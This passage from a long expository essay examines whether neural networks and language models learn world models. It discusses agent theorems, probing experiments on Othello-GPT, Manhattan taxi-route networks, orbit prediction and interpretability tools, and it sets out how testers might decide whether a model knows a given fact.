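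But neither theorem shows whether a network that only continues text represents the things the text is about, such as gardens and doors. In both theorems, the "world" is whatever the agent's actions affect. When a base model continues a text, the state is the text so far, the action is to add a token, and the result is always the same text with one more token. An agent could have a complete model of that world without representing anything in Okayama.

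Predicting the next token can require estimating what will happen much later. To continue "The flight leaves at noon, so we should set off at", a model needs an estimate of how long it takes to get to an airport. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the same training objective can teach different things depending on the context. If a report describes an action and then its result, predicting the next words means predicting the action's effect. If it describes a situation and then what someone did, predicting the next words is practice in choosing actions. This gives a model an opportunity to learn how the world works, but doesn't prove that it must.

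The first theorem becomes more relevant when developers turn a language model into an agent that runs programs or deals with hotel guests over many steps. The agent's actions then affect a computer or a hotel, and its goals are no longer myopic. The theorem applies only if the agent meets its assumptions.

### How far the assumptions reach

A real hotel fails most of these conditions. The robot can't see through closed doors, the garden door sticks more in winter, and nobody can make a smashed vase whole again. Language models also usually choose tokens with some randomness.

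Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions, allowing agents that choose at random and environments that the agent can only partly observe. He still assumes a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other.

For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half. Otherwise the robot could meet the standard without having learned anything about the door, by tossing a coin to decide whether to flash or beep. One of the two alternatives must come true, so a coin toss gives it a 50% chance of success, which is always at least half the best possible chance. Below one half, the theorem holds, but the estimates are less accurate than for an agent whose choices involve no randomness.

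The result for partly observed environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This is because the goals refer to the real states. The agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times, and it only has to get its first choice between flashing and beeping right. As Cifuentes notes, it may achieve a goal without realising it. It is hard to see how such an agent could have learned the probabilities unless someone told it which goals it had achieved. He adds that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to encode the true probabilities. Most of the tasks people give to language models are between these two cases, since a user wants the program to work but the model gets only the test results.

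Both versions also make the demanding assumption that the agent is equally competent across a whole class of goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that chooses actions based only on the goal and the current state can't keep to any fixed failure rate below 1 as goals get longer. So we can't always get a more accurate model out of a mediocre agent by giving it longer goals, because once the goals are long enough, the agent will no longer meet the theorem's conditions.

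They replace the general guarantee with a local one. If an agent does well at goals that test a single transition, it must encode that transition accurately, even if it gets others wrong. In a maze with 625 states, their agents reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when the key and door were at transitions that had passed the test. The agents often went round in circles when they had to fetch a pen and write on paper at transitions that had failed it. The test is useful only if the examiner already has a good estimate of the transition's true probability.

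A local guarantee is better suited to questions about knowledge. We can credit someone with knowing how the hotel's garden door behaves even if she knows nothing about the attic door.

### Encoding a model and using one

Richens and colleagues use "world model" as a technical term from reinforcement learning, for any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities. Cognitive scientists also require a world model to be something the system contains and uses. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

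Suppose an engineer writes down the best first action for each of the either-or goals about the garden door, and the robot looks up its answer. The switch from "beep" to "flash" at k = 7 encodes the probability that the door opens just as well as before. But nothing in the robot stands for the door, and we are the ones who calculate the probability from its answers.

A defender of the theorem could reply that no list could make an agent competent at *all* goals. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 100 combinations of state and action, and any set of these can serve as a sub-goal. That gives 2¹⁰⁰ sets, or about 10³⁰, without counting sequences of sub-goals. Like Block's table, the list would be too long to store, so the agent must have a more compact method, such as storing the transition probabilities once and planning with them. This is a good argument, but it depends on the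 limits of memory, not on the theorem, and it leaves open which compact method a given network has learned. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) argues that this depends on how training's bias towards simple solutions, the tasks and the network's architecture interact.

Transition probabilities also contain only part of the causal structure that cognitive scientists have in mind. They specify what will probably happen if the agent acts. But suppose each state records whether a pump is running and whether a pipe is warm. The probabilities may show how often the two occur together after each action without showing whether the pump warms the pipe or the warm pipe switches on the pump. An agent can achieve all its goals in this boiler room without knowing which is true. It would need to know to cope with changes to the boiler room itself, and Richens and Everitt proved in 2024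 that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, take the opposite approach and define a world model by what is inside the network. They don't assume that perfect performance implies one, since a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far. Their example of a network that does use a world model controls a robot vacuum cleaner. It takes in a camera image and outputs instructions to the motors. In between, the network's activity represents the robot's position on a simple floor plan, and this position is enough to determine what the motors do. A simple calculation must be able to read the position from the activity but not directly from the camera image, since otherwise the network need not have worked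 it out.

This definition concerns whether the network represents the current state of the world, while the theorem concerns what actions will do to that state. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions for later work. A network could represent its position on the floor plan without encoding where a left turn would take it. Its choices could also encode the results of every turn even if no part of the network represented the plan.

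An experiment by Letcher and colleagues shows that the difference between encoding information and using it matters in practice. They trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to certain positions, then extracted the model implicit in its reward estimates. New policies trained entirely inside this model could make the arm reach chosen speeds almost as well as possible. The original agent, which had only ever pursued positions, had encoded enough about how the arm moves to achieve these new goals, but the researchers had to extract that information and train other policies to use it.

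Brooks could accept all of this. If one of his robots became versatile enough, its behaviour would encode how the office works, and a patient engineer could extract a floor plan from it. He denied that the robot's parts need to use such a plan, and the theorem doesn't show that they do.

Suppose a tennis player is good at returning a certain opponent's serve. A coach could calculate from where she stands and when she swings that the serve travels at about 180 kilometres an hour. Her movements encode the speed, and she certainly knows how to return the serve. But it would be odd to say that she knows how fast it is if she has no idea whether it is faster than another player's serve and can't warn her doubles partner about it. If she can do these things, she does seem to know, even if she has never put a number on it.

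So knowing a fact depends more on being able to use information than on encoding it. The system itself has to be able to use the information for more than the one kind of choice from which an observer could extract it. Stalnaker's account requires this, and the robot with the engineer's list doesn't meet the requirement. Paul's conditions for instrumental knowledge are easier to meet, since choosing between a flash and a beep is arguably a well-defined task.

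However, a system can use information without a separate component that resembles a map. The tennis player could know that this serve is faster than most even if she has no inner simulation of the ball's flight. For worldly knowledge, she would need a model from which she could also work out how the same serve would bounce on wet grass. The theorem shows that a sufficiently capable agent has the information for part of such a model. The agent's choices alone can't establish whether it uses the same internal state to plan, predict and answer questions, because that depends on how it works inside.

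## What has been found inside trained models

Researchers can record every number that a network computes while it answers a question, whereas nobody can record everything that happens in a tennis player's brain as she returns a serve. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token by a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Activations are hard to interpret because none of them has a label such as "position of the garden".

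### What a probe shows

A probe is a simple decoder that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose an engineer wants to find out whether the hotel's chatbot represents which room a guest is in. She collects activations from thousands of conversations in which she knows the room, trains a probe to predict the room from them, and then tries it on new conversations. If x is the list of activations, a linear probe has a list of weights w for each room, calculates

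w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

and chooses the room with the highest total.

If the probe is usually right, the activations contain information about the room. But the probe, rather than the network, may be computing the room from traces of the guest's words. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and try the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. If that probe does nearly as well, the original network's training contributed little to the result.

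Even if the network worked out the room, it may never use the result. The engineer can check by changing the activations partway through the calculation until the probe's output switches from "dining room" to "kitchen". If the chatbot then gives directions from the kitchen, it was probably using the information that the probe reads.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Yildirim and Paul drew support from experiments on board games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) reported the best known of these in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small network called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing which moves are legal requires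 keeping track of the board.

Othello-GPT's input consisted only of lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. Nothing in these lists showed that the squares form a grid or that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that opened with one particular move of the four possible, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

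They then tested whether probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares. A slightly more complex probe had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe read one square differently, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. If its predictions had stayed the same, the average would have been 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59. The network can't have seen those boards in training, so it must have computed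 the legal moves from the altered board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why the linear probes had failed. The network doesn't represent discs as black or white. It represents them as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Let m be +1 for the player's own disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

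c = m × t.

A linear probe can add activations but can't multiply them, so it can't recover c from m and t. Nanda and colleagues instead trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", and these probes got up to 99.6% of the squares right. Editing the board also became simpler, because adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner. After these edits, the network made an average of 0.10 errors.

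The first linear probes failed because people were looking for the wrong concept. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a model, since the network may represent the same facts in terms nobody has thought to look for.

Larger networks trained on Othello also learn the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features, so the original result is unlikely to have been a quirk of one small network. The study doesn't show that a language model learns such a board from ordinary text.

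### One board or many local rules?

A person following a game of Othello would update the board after each move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to do this for a game that can last 60 moves, so it must work out much of the board at once.

Some researchers who have studied how it does so think that it has no coherent model of the game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that the model's calculations look like a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb. One such rule might be that if someone has just played at A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, those two discs probably changed colour. The rule is sometimes wrong, and other rules then have to correct it.

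These findings concern how the network works out the board, not whether it represents one. People use shading, overlap and other rough cues to judge how far away a wall is, and they still see a room. A network that has to check the whole board in a few steps will also tend to use many small checks in parallel, even if a short set of rules could describe them all. The local rules are evidence against a world model mainly if they produce incoherent boards, or if the network can choose its moves without using the board.

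There is some evidence that the Othello network can find legal moves without first representing the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which it finished working out the board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet when they edited the network's internal representation of the board at that stage, the predicted moves still changed to match, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

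Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them a little more to report the whole board. The reported boards were often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. This is another sign that such networks keep only what they need, since they seem to have recovered just enough of the board to choose a move.

However, some of their other results are more favourable to the networks. They trained one to identify which colour had more discs, a task unrelated to its earlier training. It got 96% right, compared with 75% for a network that started from random weights. So in learning to predict moves, it had picked up information about the board that was useful for another task.

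### Colours, places and dates

Othello-GPT was not trained on language, so it can't show what models learn from ordinary text, but some earlier studies looked at this directly. According to Li and colleagues, Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that activations in BERT, an early language model, were geometrically related to a standard three-dimensional colour space, in which similar colours are close together. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick showed that language models could learn from examples in a prompt to relate words for colours and directions to a simple model world, such as a grid on which "north" means up. Both studies concern small, simple structures.

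Gurnee and Tegmark looked for something more like an atlas in 2023. *LaGO* (2026) summarises their result as showing that linear probes can read information about space and time from a language model's activations. For places, this means finding two lists of weights, u and v, so that

f(place) = (u · x, v · x)

gives roughly the right position on a map, where x is the list of activations for the place's name. If f puts Okayama west of Kyoto and both of them far from Leeds, it preserves some of the structure of the world.

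This is good evidence that text contains enough information for a model to learn roughly where places are. But the probe may rely on something less specific than a position, such as which country a city is in. And a model that represents positions might still answer questions about distance by recalling what people have written. If a researcher could edit the model's activations to place Okayama in the north of Japan, and the model then changed its answers about the distance to Kyoto, the climate and the best route from Tokyo, that would be much better evidence that it uses a map.

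### Good directions from an impossible map

In earlier work, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied networks that give directions. They used records of taxi rides in Manhattan to produce millions of routes, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east", and trained networks to predict the next turn. Given new starts and destinations, the network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A linear probe could also read the current street corner from its activations 91% of the time.

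This network passed the usual tests of whether it had learned the map, but Vafa and colleagues point out that checking one move at a time is a weak test. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. The only illegal move is choosing a full column. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move from more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the game.

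Their own tests compare whole sequences. Suppose one driver goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. The ways they can continue are now the same. Let q(s) be the corner and destination after a sequence of turns s, and let L(s) be the set of continuations that the network treats as possible, meaning that it gives every turn in them a probability above 1%. A network that has recovered the map should meet two conditions:

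- if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(s₁) = L(s₂);
- if q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂), then L(s₁) ≠ L(s₂).

The network that gave the shortest routes met the first condition for only about 10% of the pairs tested. It usually treated the same corner as two different places when two routes reached it by different streets.

This made the network fragile. The researchers introduced detours by replacing some of its turns with random legal ones, and it had to continue from there. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The table compares five networks, including two that Li and colleagues had trained on Othello.

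| What the network learned from | Training sequences | Treats equivalent positions alike | Valid routes or games with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 2.9 million | 10% | 69% |
| Shortest routes in varying traffic | 31 million | 5% | 52% |
| Random drives | 91 million | 50% | 99% |
| Championship Othello games | about 110,000 | 0% | 66% |
| Random Othello games | 20 million | 98% | 99% |

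In both domains, the network that learned from random moves did best. It also had the most data, which may be part of the reason. But the second network, which was much larger than the first and had more than ten times as much data, did no better than the first. A more likely explanation is that random moves cover parts of the domain that the best moves miss.

The first test is strict, since a pair fails if the network treats even one continuation differently. It may also penalise good predictions. Two championship games can reach the same position by different moves, and the order of those moves may reveal something about the players and what they will do next. A network that predicts people's moves well should use that information. The detour results are harder to excuse, because a driver who knows the city can recover from one wrong turn.

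Even the network that learned from random drives represented Manhattan's streets inaccurately. Vafa and colleagues asked it for 6,400 routes and drew the streets that these routes implied. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes don't fully explain the network's errors.

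A probe could nevertheless read the current intersection from this network 99% of the time, even though the network misrepresented how the streets connect. Successful probes for each separate fact therefore don't show that the network's representations of those facts are consistent with one another.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models that solved puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated them alike in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. Researchers still use the taxi routes as a test. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses them because they reveal mistakes, such as broken connections between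 streets, that are hard to detect by checking one step at a time.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A street map leaves out causes, but an orbit has a well-understood cause. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They wanted to know whether it had found Newton's law of gravity, which says that the force between a sun and a planet is

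F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network learned something new, rather than probing its activations. Any learner that sees only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its guesses reveal its assumptions. A physicist who saw the force at a few points along an orbit would guess that the force depends on mass and distance. The researchers trained the network a little more on some examples of forces and had it predict the rest. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions.

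The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered the right law every time, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

They also gave a smaller version of the task to three large language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's path and the force at ten points, and most of its predictions for the other points were poor. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the training data of all three. But the prompt didn't label the values as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems, so the result shows at most that these models didn't recognise where the law applied.

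Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the original network failed largely because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins and given each bin its own token. Nothing in the input showed which bins were next to each other, so the network had to learn the layout of space first, and learned it only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

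These networks predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how much of the past they could see. The reason becomes clear from the mathematics. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun, M the sun's mass and Δt a short time, then approximately

**r**(t + Δt) = 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − (GM / r³) **r**(t) (Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network given only the last two positions has to calculate something like this pull, while one given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

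Liu and colleagues found evidence of both. They used R² to measure how well linear probes could read each quantity, where 1 is a perfect reading and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the shape of the ellipse. With a hundred, it was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Because these results rely on probes, they are better evidence of what researchers can read from the networks than of what the networks use.

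The networks given more of the past predicted more accurately, although they seem to have been fitting curves. Better prediction therefore didn't lead to a better understanding of causes. A network that fits ellipses could predict where a planet will be next month, but the ellipse alone wouldn't be enough to predict what would happen if the sun lost half its mass.

This is a difficulty for Yildirim and Paul's definition, which requires a causal model. Astronomers could predict eclipses long before Newton, and it would be strange to deny that they knew when the next one was due. They may have had a causal model of how one body blocks the light from another, but not of why the bodies move as they do. A causal model of part of a process must therefore sometimes be enough for knowledge.

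### What models keep when they plan

A task may require only an incomplete model of the situation. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, give the example of a text that says which objects are in which boxes. Someone who only has to say how many objects each box contains can forget which objects they are, but then she can't say what happens if somebody moves the key to another box.

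A state of the world can be simplified in several ways. The most detailed version keeps enough information to predict what every action will lead to. A coarser one keeps only how useful each action is for reaching the goal, and the coarsest keeps only which action is best. If the goal is to move a letter to the next basket, the coarsest version might be "pick up the letter", with no record of what is in the other baskets.

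One study tested what information about the world language models keep when they plan. It gave the models a written description of containers and objects and a target arrangement, asked what to do next, and probed their activations during planning. The models that did reasonably well, including some from the Llama and Mistral families, tended to keep what mattered to the goal and drop more general information about the world. This fits the trade-off Yildirim and Paul described between detail and the resources it requires.

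Li, Cao and Cheung also offer a different explanation of the Othello experiment. A list of all the legal moves is enough to work out most of the board, so a network that predicts legal moves has to represent most of the board. Othello-GPT may have learned only what its task required, rather than a general model of its world that it could use for other tasks. The experiments with edited boards still show that it used what it learned.

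Probes of a language model may therefore give different results depending on what the model is doing. A model directing a guest to the garden may represent only the next door, not the rest of the building. Failing to find a representation of the kitchen at that point wouldn't show that the model couldn't form one if she asked about lunch.

### From small networks to large language models

Most of the networks in these experiments had fewer than two billion weights and learned about a single, simple world. The clearest successes came when the training data covered that world evenly, as random Othello games do. Text covers the world much less evenly. People write a lot about Paris but very little about most villages, and they seldom mention what everyone can see. In this respect, text is more like the shortest taxi routes than the random drives.

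But text contains much more than lists of turns. Writers give directions, complain about closed roads, describe accidents and correct each other's mistakes. A single model of a city may be more useful for predicting all of this than for predicting only the next turn. Large language models also learn from the results of their own actions when developers train them as agents. So neither Othello-GPT's success nor the taxi network's failure settles what a large model has learned about a particular subject.

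In October 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that they had found geometric structure in how a language model carries out a counting task. More recently, researchers have tried to translate activations into words without first deciding what to look for. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations in a middle layer tend to affect what the model writes later and uses this to list the concepts the model is representing.

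For example, someone might ask a model for the capital of the country where Koraku-en is. If the lens showed "Japan" in the middle layers before the model answered "Tokyo", this would suggest that the model had worked out the country first instead of connecting the garden directly with Tokyo. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that an improved version of the lens reveals such intermediate steps better, though they describe the work as preliminary.

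Such methods are becoming more useful as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. In December 2026, he announced that his team at Anthropic had shifted from seeking a full understanding of how networks work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team thinks that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

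This is a mixed result for the question of knowledge. A translation can reveal that a model is representing Japan, which helps explain what led to an answer. But a list of concepts doesn't show how the model relates them, as Chalmers pointed out about Koraku-en and Okayama, or whether the same state would guide the model's answers to other questions. To show that a large model has a coherent map of Japan, researchers would need something closer to the complete account that has proven difficult to produce.

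### How much structure is enough?

Worldly knowledge can't reasonably require a perfect world model, because then nobody would have worldly knowledge of geography. People are often surprised to learn that Rome is further north than New York, but they still know that Rome is in Italy.

It makes more sense to look at the part of the model that bears on a given proposition. If a chatbot knows that the garden is behind the house, one inner state should guide all its answers about where the garden is, as on Stalnaker's account. Editing that state should then change those answers together. For worldly knowledge, the chatbot should also be able to use the state to work out what would happen if someone locked the dining room. It could have this knowledge even if its map of the house included an impossible corridor in the attic.

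By this standard, Othello-GPT comes fairly close to worldly knowledge of which discs are on which squares. Its internal board matches the real one, it makes the same predictions when different orders of play reach the same position, and editing one square of its internal board changes its moves in the right way. But it can do little with the board except choose legal moves, and its world contains no causes beyond the rules of the game. The network that learned the shortest taxi routes falls well short, because it has instrumental knowledge of many routes only when it doesn't have to take a detour.

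Yildirim and Paul can therefore cite one network that recovered much of the structure behind its data and another that became very capable without doing so. Both cases support their distinction between instrumental and worldly knowledge. The experiments give less support to their suggestion that language models have a limited amount of worldly knowledge, because the best evidence comes from networks that learned from games instead of text.

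Goddu and colleagues can accept all these results, since they hold that a tool containing an accurate map is still a tool. But they can no longer support that view by saying that a network trained to predict sequences learns nothing about what produced those sequences.

The editing experiments fit interpretationism well, since one change to Othello-GPT's board explains many changes in its moves, much as one change of belief explains many changes in what a person does. But an interpreter who had seen only the taxi network's usual routes would say that it knows Manhattan, and would expect it to find its way back after a wrong turn. After seeing it fail, she would have to credit it with something narrower, such as knowing which turn usually comes next on the way to a given address.

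## How to test whether a model knows a given fact

A test of ordinary journeys would not have exposed the gaps in the taxi network's map of Manhattan. To decide whether a test should include detours, the tester first has to define what it means to know the way. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophers and restated each so that researchers could check whether a language model meets it.

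| Definition | Philosopher | What a model needs in order to know that p |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Crispin Sartwell | p is true, and the model believes p, believes everything that follows from p and believes nothing that rules p out |
| Justified true belief | Robert Nozick | p is true, the model believes p, and there is a justification that people can at least partly trace |
| Knowledge as basic | Timothy Williamson | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
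| Intellectual virtue | Linda Zagzebski | p is true, and the model believes p only because it was aiming at the truth |
| Useful prediction | J. L. Austin | The model probably knows p, and probably also knows the relevant things that follow from p |

Believing p here means being more confident of p than of the alternatives. The knowledge bank is a loose version of Williamson's view that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief and other ingredients.

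Suppose a model fills the blank in "The capital of Germany is __" with "Berlin". Even if the model is confident, this one correct answer doesn't show whether the model also believes what follows, such as that Hamburg is not the capital, so it can't establish true belief in Sartwell's sense or useful prediction. It also doesn't show why the model chose the word, which matters for justification and virtue. One correct answer is enough only if a model knows whatever it outputs, which is one way to understand the knowledge bank. Fierro and colleagues advise against this reading because it removes the difference between knowing something and asserting it.

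They tried some of the definitions on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that they are, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore doesn't know the fact by the true-belief definition. It does know it by the useful-prediction definition, because its beliefs about mammals are true of nearly all of them. It also has a justification, since it could explain step by step that platypuses have fur and produce milk but belong to an unusual group of mammals that lay eggs.

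The true-belief definition is too strict for people as well. People say that birds fly even though they know about penguins, and a zoologist might likewise say that mammals don't lay eggs. People also don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If they did, every mathematician who accepted the usual axioms would have believed Fermat's Last Theorem long before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Austin's definition avoids this problem, but testers must then decide which consequences are relevant.

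Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and more than a third computer scientists. Intellectual virtue was the most popular definition, with support from 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. Justified true belief had support from 47% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. The groups disagreed about true belief, which 52% of the computer scientists accepted and 49% of the philosophers rejected. Among the philosophers, 84% rejected the knowledge bank and 60% rejected useful prediction. Among the computer scientists, 57% rejected the knowledge bank, but opinion on useful prediction was divided, with 31% for and 36% against.

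This makes a test hard to design, because nobody yet knows how to check whether a model's answer was an act of intellectual virtue. The survey also asked whether language models know things.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

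The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. The respondents were volunteers, and only about 38 were computer scientists, so small differences mean little. They were also judging the models of 2024. But just 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things.

### How many right answers are enough?

Whatever the definition, a tester has to work out how much a run of right answers shows. If a model answers correctly with probability r each time, and the runs are independent, the probability of n right answers in a row is rⁿ. The lowest rate that is still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the r for which

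rⁿ = 0.05.

| Right answers without a mistake | Lowest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A model that is wrong a quarter of the time would still get a perfect score in about one in eighteen ten-run tests. To show that a model is at least 95% reliable, a tester needs 59 independent runs without a mistake, or 93 runs if the model makes one mistake.

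GPT-4's ten right answers about the ball and the box therefore show only that its rate of correct answers for that wording was probably at least 74%. With two right answers out of ten about the sphere and the cube, its rate for that wording was probably no higher than 51%. These samples are small, but the difference between them is unlikely to be chance. If the wording had made no difference, the probability that all eight mistakes came from the second wording would be about 1 in 2,800.

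Asking about the ball and the box another 49 times would not have revealed the problem. If a model always picks its most probable token, it will normally give the same answer every time, and 59 runs show no more than one. If it picks tokens with some randomness, repeating the question measures only how much that randomness affects the answer. Statisticians have a formula for samples like this. If a tester runs each wording m times, and answers to the same wording have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth about

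n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With six wordings, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.8, the 60 answers are worth about seven. She would learn much more from 60 different questions.

### What to vary

Changing the nouns is a good start, but for newer models, reversing a question may be a harder test than rewording it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they asked two questions in the direction in which Wikipedia states it and two in reverse. For example, they might ask where Oasis played its first gig and, in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Wording made no significant difference to the overall results, but direction did. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.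 Wording may still have affected the recall of individual facts, since the comparison was between whole sets of answers.

The tester also has to decide how to combine the results. Calderon and colleagues say that a model knows a fact only if it answers each of the four questions correctly in more than half of eight attempts. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, count a fact as known if at least one of three prompts produces the right answer. If the two wordings given to GPT-4 were the whole test, it would count as knowing that the ball goes on the box under the second rule but not under the first.

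The looser rule suited Brink and colleagues, who wanted to tell whether a model was answering from memory or from its prompt and so had to be sure that the facts they labelled unknown were not in its memory. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs the stricter rule. Even that rule gives weak evidence about a single fact, because five right answers out of eight are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 29%. It works better for comparing models over thousands of facts.

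Tests should also cover related facts and new situations. If a model says that Koraku-en is in Okayama, a tester can ask which famous garden a visitor to Okayama might see, or have it plan a day trip to the garden from Kyoto. She should include conversations in which the user insists that the garden is somewhere else. When she is testing whether the model remembers the location, she has to leave Okayama out of the prompt so that the answer comes from the model.

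### One fact, two verdicts

Suppose the fact is that a ball balances more easily on a box than a box does on a ball. The tests might look like this.

| Test | Needed for instrumental knowledge? | Needed for worldly knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a ball and a box | Yes | Yes |
| Ask about a sphere and a cube, or a marble and a brick | Yes, if the claim covers such wordings | Yes |
| Have the model choose how to stack the objects in a story | Yes, if the claim covers such tasks | Yes |
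| Change the objects or the forces on them | No | Yes |
| Check that a model of the objects produces the answers | No | Yes |

On Yildirim and Paul's account, GPT-4 probably had instrumental knowledge of this fact in 2023. It had the broad abilities they require, and it answered correctly when they asked about a ball and a box. Under Paul's later condition, the answer depends on the context, because of the generality problem. GPT-4 may have been reliable about balls and boxes, but it was right in only 12 of 20 runs across both wordings, too few to count as knowing the general fact.

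The same results count against worldly knowledge, since anyone using a model of the objects would give the same answer whatever they are called.

If a newer model correctly answers 59 questions with different nouns and wordings, there is good reason to credit it with instrumental knowledge over that range. To find out whether it also has worldly knowledge, the tester could let half the air out of the ball, put a shallow dent in the top of the box, or move both objects to a space station in orbit. Someone who can simulate the objects will see that the soft ball makes a better base for the box, that the dent helps to hold the ball, and that in orbit neither object will fall off the other.

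A model that fails these questions may know the original fact only instrumentally. Passing them is good evidence of worldly knowledge, although the model might be relying on what people have written about soft balls and space stations. Unusual combinations make this less likely. A tester with access to the network could also look for a state that represents the objects, edit it, and see whether the answers change together, as researchers did with Othello-GPT's board.

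### Tests made for people

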